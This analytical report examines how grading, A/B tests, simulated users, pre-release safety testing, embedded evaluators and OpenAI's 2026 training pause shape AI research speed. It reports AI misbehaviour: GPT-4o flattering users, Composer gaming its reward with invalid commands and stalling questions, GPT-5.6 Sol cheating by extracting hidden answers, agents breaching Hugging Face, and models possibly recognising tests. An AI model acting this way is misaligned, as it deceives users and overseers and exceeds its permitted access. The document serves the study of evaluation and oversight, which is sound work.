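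Grading is much harder for the proof that OpenAI released on October 26, 2026. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had already checked the proof, but a committee of five outside experts didn't accept it until November. Deciding whether a long list of formal definitions amounts to a quantum theory takes knowledge of both physics and mathematics. The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, which a proof checker does not test.

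The checker shortened the human review, and the weeks it still took need not have delayed further research. Once the checker had passed the proof, other mathematicians could start to build on it while the committee was reading, with little risk of having to throw their work away. That risk would have been much greater with an unchecked proof of the same length.

Most AI research has nothing like a proof checker. A program can verify that one model scores higher than another on a test, but not that the test measures anything useful or that the improvement will carry over to a larger model.

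### One-off and recurring grading

Whether grading limits the pace of research depends largely on how often people have to do it. Suppose that an expert takes a day to grade the result of each experiment, or can spend ten days writing a scoring rule that replaces this work. If each experiment depends on the last, a project of 50 experiments takes this long:

| Length of each experiment | Graded by hand | With a scoring rule |
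|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 days | 60 days |
| 0.1 days | 55 days | 15 days |

The rule makes the project 1.7 times faster when experiments take a day, and 3.7 times faster when they take a tenth of a day. In either case, it takes ten experiments to recover the time spent on the rule. As agents and chips make experiments faster, companies have more reason to choose problems they can score, and research may shift toward those problems even if others matter more.

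TASTE and Epoch AI's tests differ in how much human work they need for each new evaluation. The researchers spent a total of about 90 hours on the reading and discussion for TASTE. Because the proposals don't change, anyone can test a new model against the same judgments without more work from the researchers, as Wang did in November. Epoch AI also wrote its criteria in advance, but a person has to apply them to each new piece of work.

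Past peer review is a cheaper source of reusable judgments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. It has more than ten times as many examples as TASTE has pairs. But the reviewers had read finished papers, so their scores partly reflect results that nobody can know when choosing between proposals.

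Reusable judgments can test a model judge, but they don't make it reliable on new work. A company that uses one has to keep comparing it with experts, at least whenever the judge or the model it grades changes. With a good judge, this might take a few days for each generation of models rather than a day for each experiment. The best results so far, 60% in TASTE and 66% in GDPval, are too low for a company to go long without checking the judge.

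Experts have to grade results in every cycle when each result is a new kind of thing and determines what to do next. Examples include interpreting a surprising experiment and deciding whether a research direction has run out. Agents can still run many experiments between these decisions if they have a rough score to work with, and an expert can then examine the few results that seem worth pursuing. If each verdict takes a day, 50 experiments would need 5 days of grading with a verdict after every tenth experiment, instead of 50 days with a verdict after each one. The danger is that the agents spend all ten experiments improving the score in a way the expert would have rejected after the first.

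## User feedback and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts can judge a chatbot's answers, but only users can show how people react to it in ordinary life. Companies study these reactions with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare what the two groups do. OpenAI relied on such a test in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the test liked the new version, and OpenAI released it to everyone. The company withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter people or agree with them even when they were wrong.

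### The update and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each combined many small changes to the training that follows a model's initial training. OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

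Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreeable answers, as paid annotators sometimes do.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The fixed tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, but some of the staff said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the company's published guidelines for its models.

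*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had narrowed many candidates to a handful for the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's leaders chose HH on the basis of the test results.

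OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The staff gave their warning before the release, so OpenAI could have acted on it without waiting for more evidence. The company has since changed its approval process so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. This trial phase takes extra time, though OpenAI didn't say how much. These changes apply to releases and need not delay research.

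### Would a longer test have helped?

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But users noticed the sycophancy within a weekend of the update's public release, so the length of the earlier A/B test may not explain why it missed the problem. Users could complain in their own words, whereas the test recorded ratings, preferences and usage.

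The version that OpenAI restored is also evidence against simply waiting longer. It had been the default since late March, and hundreds of millions of people had used it for about a month without OpenAI withdrawing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

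Experiments suggest that sycophantic chatbots score well on the usual measures. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who got sycophantic answers rated them more highly, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to return. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot talked with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day. Throughout, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots wanted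 to continue with the sycophantic one.

A three-week test that used only the ratings would therefore still have favored the sycophantic version. To detect the harm, the company would have had to ask about users' lives outside the chat.

Some evidence points the other way. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it either more or less relationship-seeking, for example in how much it joked, expressed emotions or talked about itself. About 2,000 British adults talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead was only 4 points. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would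 disappear after about 11 more sessions, so a six-week test might have had a different winner from a one-day test.

The finding supports OpenAI's point about short-term feedback, since people's first reactions overstated how engaging they would find the model later. However, relationship-seeking differs somewhat from sycophancy, and the lead might have leveled off. The relationship-seeking versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, which a company that counts daily visits could mistake for satisfaction.

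Testing GPT-4o's answers directly for sycophancy would have been much quicker than running a longer user study, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. User studies are still necessary to discover effects nobody has thought to test for, and to find out how much a known behavior harms people.

### Sample size and exposure time

An A/B test can be slow because it needs many users or because the effect takes time to appear. Suppose 50.0% of users approve of the current model's answers, and a company wants to detect a rise to 50.5%. With n users in each of two groups, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the approval rate.

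Companies commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, d. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 guards against false alarms and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. Solving for n, and rounding 2 × 2.8² up to 16, gives a common rule of thumb:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.005, the test needs 160,000 users per arm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so both arms together would have needed less than 0.1% of them. If only one user in a hundred rated an answer, the company would have had to include 32 million people, or about 6% of its weekly users. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users.

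A popular product can enroll this many users quickly, but adding users doesn't shorten the wait for an effect that takes four weeks of use to appear. The table shows how long it takes to collect results from 160,000 users per arm at different enrollment rates.

| New users per arm per day | Effect visible on the first day | Effect visible after 28 days of use |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 10 days | 38 days |
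| 160,000 | 1 day | 29 days |
| 1,600,000 | 0.1 days | 28.1 days |

A hundredfold increase in users makes the first kind of test a hundred times faster, and the second only 1.4 times faster.

Some slow effects can be detected without large samples, but rare harms can't. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a loss of social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes about 400 people per arm to detect (16/0.2²). After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company would need about 2.3 million users per arm to detect a 10% relative increase in that rate, so a small A/B test would almost certainly miss it even if the company tracked those signs.

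### Two trials that took weeks

OpenAI had studied effects that develop slowly before the April update. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

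People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The trial did not randomize time spent, so growing loneliness may have led some people to chat more. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the season or the holidays could explain the fall, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot to help check this.

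The researchers ran the trial in the fall of 2024 and published the results in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had waited for this evidence but didn't use it for the update, and it acknowledges that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

Learning also takes time to measure. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their scores improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile.

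Staggered starts stretched the trial to nine weeks, and Google replaced the model during that time. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The researchers accepted the change because an ordinary class would also use the latest version. The result is therefore more about a way of teaching with Gemini than about either model.

Such a trial would be a poor way to choose between successive models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, and detecting a further improvement of 0.05 with the same design would take about 2,000 classes. The trial ended on December 5, 2025, and Ghahramani (2026) announced the results six months later, on June 9, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Google presumably knew them earlier. AI could shorten the analysis and writing, but students would still need eight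 weeks of lessons.

### Retraining on live users within hours

Some companies can train on user feedback much faster. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. As with preference labels, training works best on data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users.

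A simplified version of the reward gives the model 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After this kind of training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

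Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, including the time for automatic regression tests. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

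Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the reward both times. The GPT-4o update had a similar fault because its training rewarded pleasing answers whether or not they were good for the user.

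Cursor has an advantage because programmers soon find out whether code works. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, while someone who takes flattering advice about a job or a marriage may not regret it for months. But Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as its agents work for hours without returning to the user, and a five-hour training cycle can't include the user's verdict on a task that takes all day.

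### Simulating users

If a model could predict how people would react, a company could avoid much of this waiting. Predicting what the new model will do is the easier part of the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes giving a candidate model the contexts of real past conversations and studying its answers. The Decoder reports that this method was right 92% of the time about whether particular kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common. Such a replay could have revealed GPT-4o's flattery before release if someone had checked the answers for it. It can't show what months of flattery do to a person, because the user's messages come from past conversations and don't respond to the new model.

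Predicting users' reactions is harder. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 comparisons from past marketing tests on a large shopping site. For each comparison, they gave a model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each would click on the old and new versions. The simulation correctly predicted whether the new version did better or worse in 70% of the comparisons.

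Always guessing "better" would have been right 57% of the time, and the real effects were so small that repeating a real test would have given an answer in the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of predictive skill, partly because their simulated customers leaned toward liking new versions. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. Correcting it with customers' earlier behavior reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 of the tests, but this correction fixes the size of the predictions more than their direction.

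Simulated users of AI agents are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who acted as customers of an airline or shop and dealt with an AI agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave all their information at once, rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and rated the agent more favorably. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

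*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can both understate and overstate an agent's success with real users. On tasks where an agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of real users in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real users. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's overall success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than many improvements a developer would want to detect.

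Better data may narrow the gap. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) builds simulated users from records of real behavior to screen designs before a live test, and tries them on 40 A/B tests. But *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out a problem with the method itself. The model may miss what matters about the change under test if the experimenter hides it, as with a human participant, but may react to the description of the experiment if the experimenter reveals it.

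For now, simulated users are most useful for discarding weak candidates and finding obvious failures. They are least reliable for predicting slow effects on people, because few long trials exist to check them against.

### Which abilities need user data?

A company can measure most of the skills involved in AI research without users, though it needs them to find out whether a chatbot is pleasant, whether a tutor teaches or whether people become dependent on an AI companion. TasteVal scored the choice of experiments with a fixed script and one chip, and a company can test code, check proofs and measure training efficiency in the same way. A company that wanted only to build a better AI researcher could skip nearly all the tests in this section.

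Coding is a partial exception, since Cursor's results show that live feedback improves coding models beyond what simulated tasks achieve. Jackson and colleagues say that the programmer is the hardest part of a programmer's environment to simulate. An AI company can get some of this feedback from its own staff without releasing anything. If it split 2,000 engineers into two groups and collected one approval rating from each engineer, it could reliably detect differences of about 6 percentage points or more. That is too coarse for tuning a mature product, but enough to notice an agent that has become much better at research. Staff can also give repeated ratings and explain what went wrong, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

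## Safety testing before release, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Outside organizations often run their own tests. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before it released the model in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing to days. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

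### Testing windows since 2023

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published dates for outside testing, mostly from system cards, the reports that companies issue on a new model's abilities and risks. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The last two rows of the table come from METR (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5, and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

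| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
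| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
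| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 days, for one cyber test |

Testing windows shortened sharply in 2024, before the Financial Times report. Since then they have ranged from three working days to three weeks, with no clear trend. The table probably exaggerates the drop, because the first two rows cover experts whom OpenAI recruited to probe its models, while most later rows cover organizations that brought their own tests. The table also omits some longer projects. For example, the news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and the UK institute worked together from May to August 2025 on safeguards for GPT-5 and another product.

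Testers can start before a model is finished if the company gives them early versions. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave testers both early versions of o3 and the final candidates. Early access keeps some of the testing from delaying the release, but the results may not hold for the released version.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that time to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before release, which roughly meets the standard, though METR's evaluation took three weeks.

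A two-week window for outside testing delays a release by the full two weeks if the model is otherwise ready when testers receive it, and not at all if the company needs that time anyway for its own tests and for preparing the product. Companies don't publish the date on which a model was otherwise ready, so the delay could be anything from zero to the full window.

Anthropic released at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, without waiting for a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo received a first version of the model on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5.

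### What takes the time

Tests take time to build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models try to break into. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on it from November 10 to 13, shortly before the model's launch. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

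The network took five months to build but didn't delay GPT-6.2 Astra, because it was ready when the model arrived. But a test that a model passes every time shows only the minimum it can do, so AISI will need a harder one. METR has a similar problem. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that most of the tasks behind its original measurements take a person eight hours or less, and that leading models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If models improve faster than people can build harder tests, a company will have to wait for a better test or release the model without one.

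Testers also have to repeat tests to find a model's full ability, since a model that fails once may succeed on another try. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier simulated network, the model got all the way through in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, there was a 70% chance that a single attempt would fail, but only about a 3% chance that all ten would (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

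Computers do most of the work in this step. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take 185 hours in sequence, almost twice the four days of testing, so AISI must have run several at once. At the median price, all twelve cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work. AISI has also released a tool that ends an evaluation automatically once the results are precise or stable enough.

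Expert red-teamers, who look for dangerous behavior by hand, take longer. OpenAI's red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, more than a month after its launch. More than 70 experts at Microsoft spent several weeks testing GPT-5. A larger team can cover more subjects, but each expert still needs time to learn how the model responds and to build on attempts that worked.

Anthropic automates part of this search with an audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Such an audit is much faster than a team of experts, but a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. METR considered this a risk in Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed.

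Someone then has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. METR (2026) ran into trouble here in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

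| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

A program can total the scores in seconds, but the estimate changed at least 24-fold depending on what counted as success. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust and relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI. An AI model could flag suspicious transcripts, but in a case like this people would want to check its verdicts because the estimate depends so heavily on them.

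The last steps are the report and the sign-off. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5. The companies also write their own reports, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated research, user safety and the model's behavior as an agent. AI can draft much of these reports, but executives still decide how much risk to accept. Neither company has published how long that decision takes.

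Some of the slowest work now happens after release, when it can influence later models but can't delay the one it covers. AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it the company's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, five weeks after that model came out. In a further review in May, METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release.

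### Why a delayed release need not delay research

Safety testing before release normally holds up only the release, since the developer's researchers can already use the model, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the models as agents working inside the companies.

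Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model, uses that model to develop the next, and reviews every model for a month. If the review delays only the release, the tenth model is finished after 60 months and released after 61. If researchers also have to wait for the review before they use a model, the tenth is finished after 69 months and released after 70. The total delay then grows by a month with each model, instead of staying at one month.

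The difference grows as development gets faster. With a research gate, a month's review makes a six-month cycle 17% longer and a two-month cycle 50% longer. With a release gate it lengthens neither, although the public is then half a generation behind the company instead of a sixth. (A real research gate would cost somewhat less than this if researchers could get useful work done with the previous model while they waited.)

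A release review also cannot prevent harm that occurs before the review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of AI may arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that tests of a final version could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. OpenAI delayed research when it halted some of its training in July 2026, but the halt was not part of a release review.

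The main counterargument is that delaying a release slows research indirectly, because sales help pay for chips and live users supply training data of the kind that Cursor uses. If a month's delay cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, the loss would equal less than 3% of the $19 billion it was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. That probably wouldn't slow research much, though the damage could last if customers left for a competitor. A delay can also help research slightly, because some of the chips needed to serve a popular new model can run experiments until it launches.

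A company can test most research skills without users, so the missing user data matters little for those skills. But public use provides some safety evidence that internal tests can't. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The commercial argument against a delay is much stronger when the delay is as long as GPT-4's. AISI published a separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. At that pace, a model that spent six months in review would be several versions out of date at launch. Its developer would have a strong reason to shorten the tests, skip some versions or start testing much earlier in training.

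### Resident evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

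Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

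OpenAI announced its own program in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations take part, each with a narrower task:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Published size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | 6 people for 4 months |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | – |
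| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | 6 weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Analyze models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | – |

Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support this. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organizations credible but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work,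 because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

As the companies and evaluators describe them, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a training run, the internal use of a model or a release. An evaluator might still persuade someone else to stop a launch. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

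Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But a right to publish without the company's approval still gives an evaluator some influence, because a company that ignored a serious warning would have to defend that choice in public.

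Resident evaluators can work while the company trains and uses its models, so at present they add little or no waiting time. They may shorten the final tests, because they will already know the model and the company's systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. This would suit a company whose models change every few weeks better than investigating each release separately.

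If a company or one of the proposed licensing laws gave these evaluators a veto over training or internal use, research would have to wait for their approval. A team of six could then hold up a company that starts training runs faster than the team can examine them.

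## OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, July and August 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its research in the summer of 2026, though no outside evaluator had the power to make it stop. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. The company also published data on how its use of chips changed, which makes this the best-measured case of people halting AI research.

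### Two holds in three weeks

In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On July 20 it shut down the container service its training relied on, which supplies isolated environments where models can run code. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the halted jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

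Much reinforcement learning needs such environments, because a model learning to program has to run the programs it writes. The computing devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the stricter system. The two-week pause on the latest models was part of this period.

OpenAI imposed the second hold after concluding, on the night of August 6, that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter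 security requirements.

On August 18, OpenAI was still holding a significant number of Astra jobs until it could move them to more secure environments, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. The large training run for a future version of Astra restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that run's hold began on July 20, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

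### Where the chips went

OpenAI's figures on how chips moved in the week after August 7 cover its reinforcement learning workloads. The 59.2% fall for Astra-class models and the 17.2% rise for other models, which offset about 85% of it, are enough to work out the relative size of the two pools. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and B is the allocation to all others, then:

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A

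B ≈ 2.9A

Other models therefore already had almost three times as many chips as Astra. For every 100 chips in these workloads, the changes were roughly as follows:

| Models | Before August 7 | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and says this interpretation matches anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

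The 59.2% drop is a poor measure of lost progress on Astra, though, because the July restrictions were already in force and most of the Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips, tested the new safety and security measures. If the mix was the same just before August 7, ordinary Astra research was using fewer than 13 of the 25.5 chips. Astra lost 15.1, so some safety testing must have ended too, perhaps because the tests were complete. OpenAI may even have done more ordinary research in the week after August 7 than in the week before, if researchers used the freed chips for ordinary experiments on other models.

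Total computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply in July, when OpenAI restricted a service that many training jobs shared, but barely changed in August, when it restricted one class of model. The scope of each hold probably explains much of the difference, since researchers who can't use a shared service have fewer places to move their work. Timing may also explain some of it, because the July shutdown was sudden, whereas by August teams had spent more than two weeks adapting to tighter security.

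### How much research was lost

The loss depends on how valuable the replacement experiments were. Suppose that every experiment was originally worth the same per chip, and that each replacement experiment was worth a fraction v of that. For every 100 chips, the loss in the week after August 7 was:

loss = 15.1 − 12.8v

If the replacements were as valuable as the experiments they replaced (v = 1), OpenAI lost about 2% of that week's research. If they were worth half as much, it lost about 9%, and if they were worthless, 15%. The loss would be larger if experiments on Astra were worth more than average, which is plausible for the company's newest model. Researchers could have asked to run the replacements earlier, but either they or the people allocating chips had preferred something else, which suggests the replacements were worth less. But a training method that works on an older model may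 also work on Astra, so the replacements were probably far from worthless.

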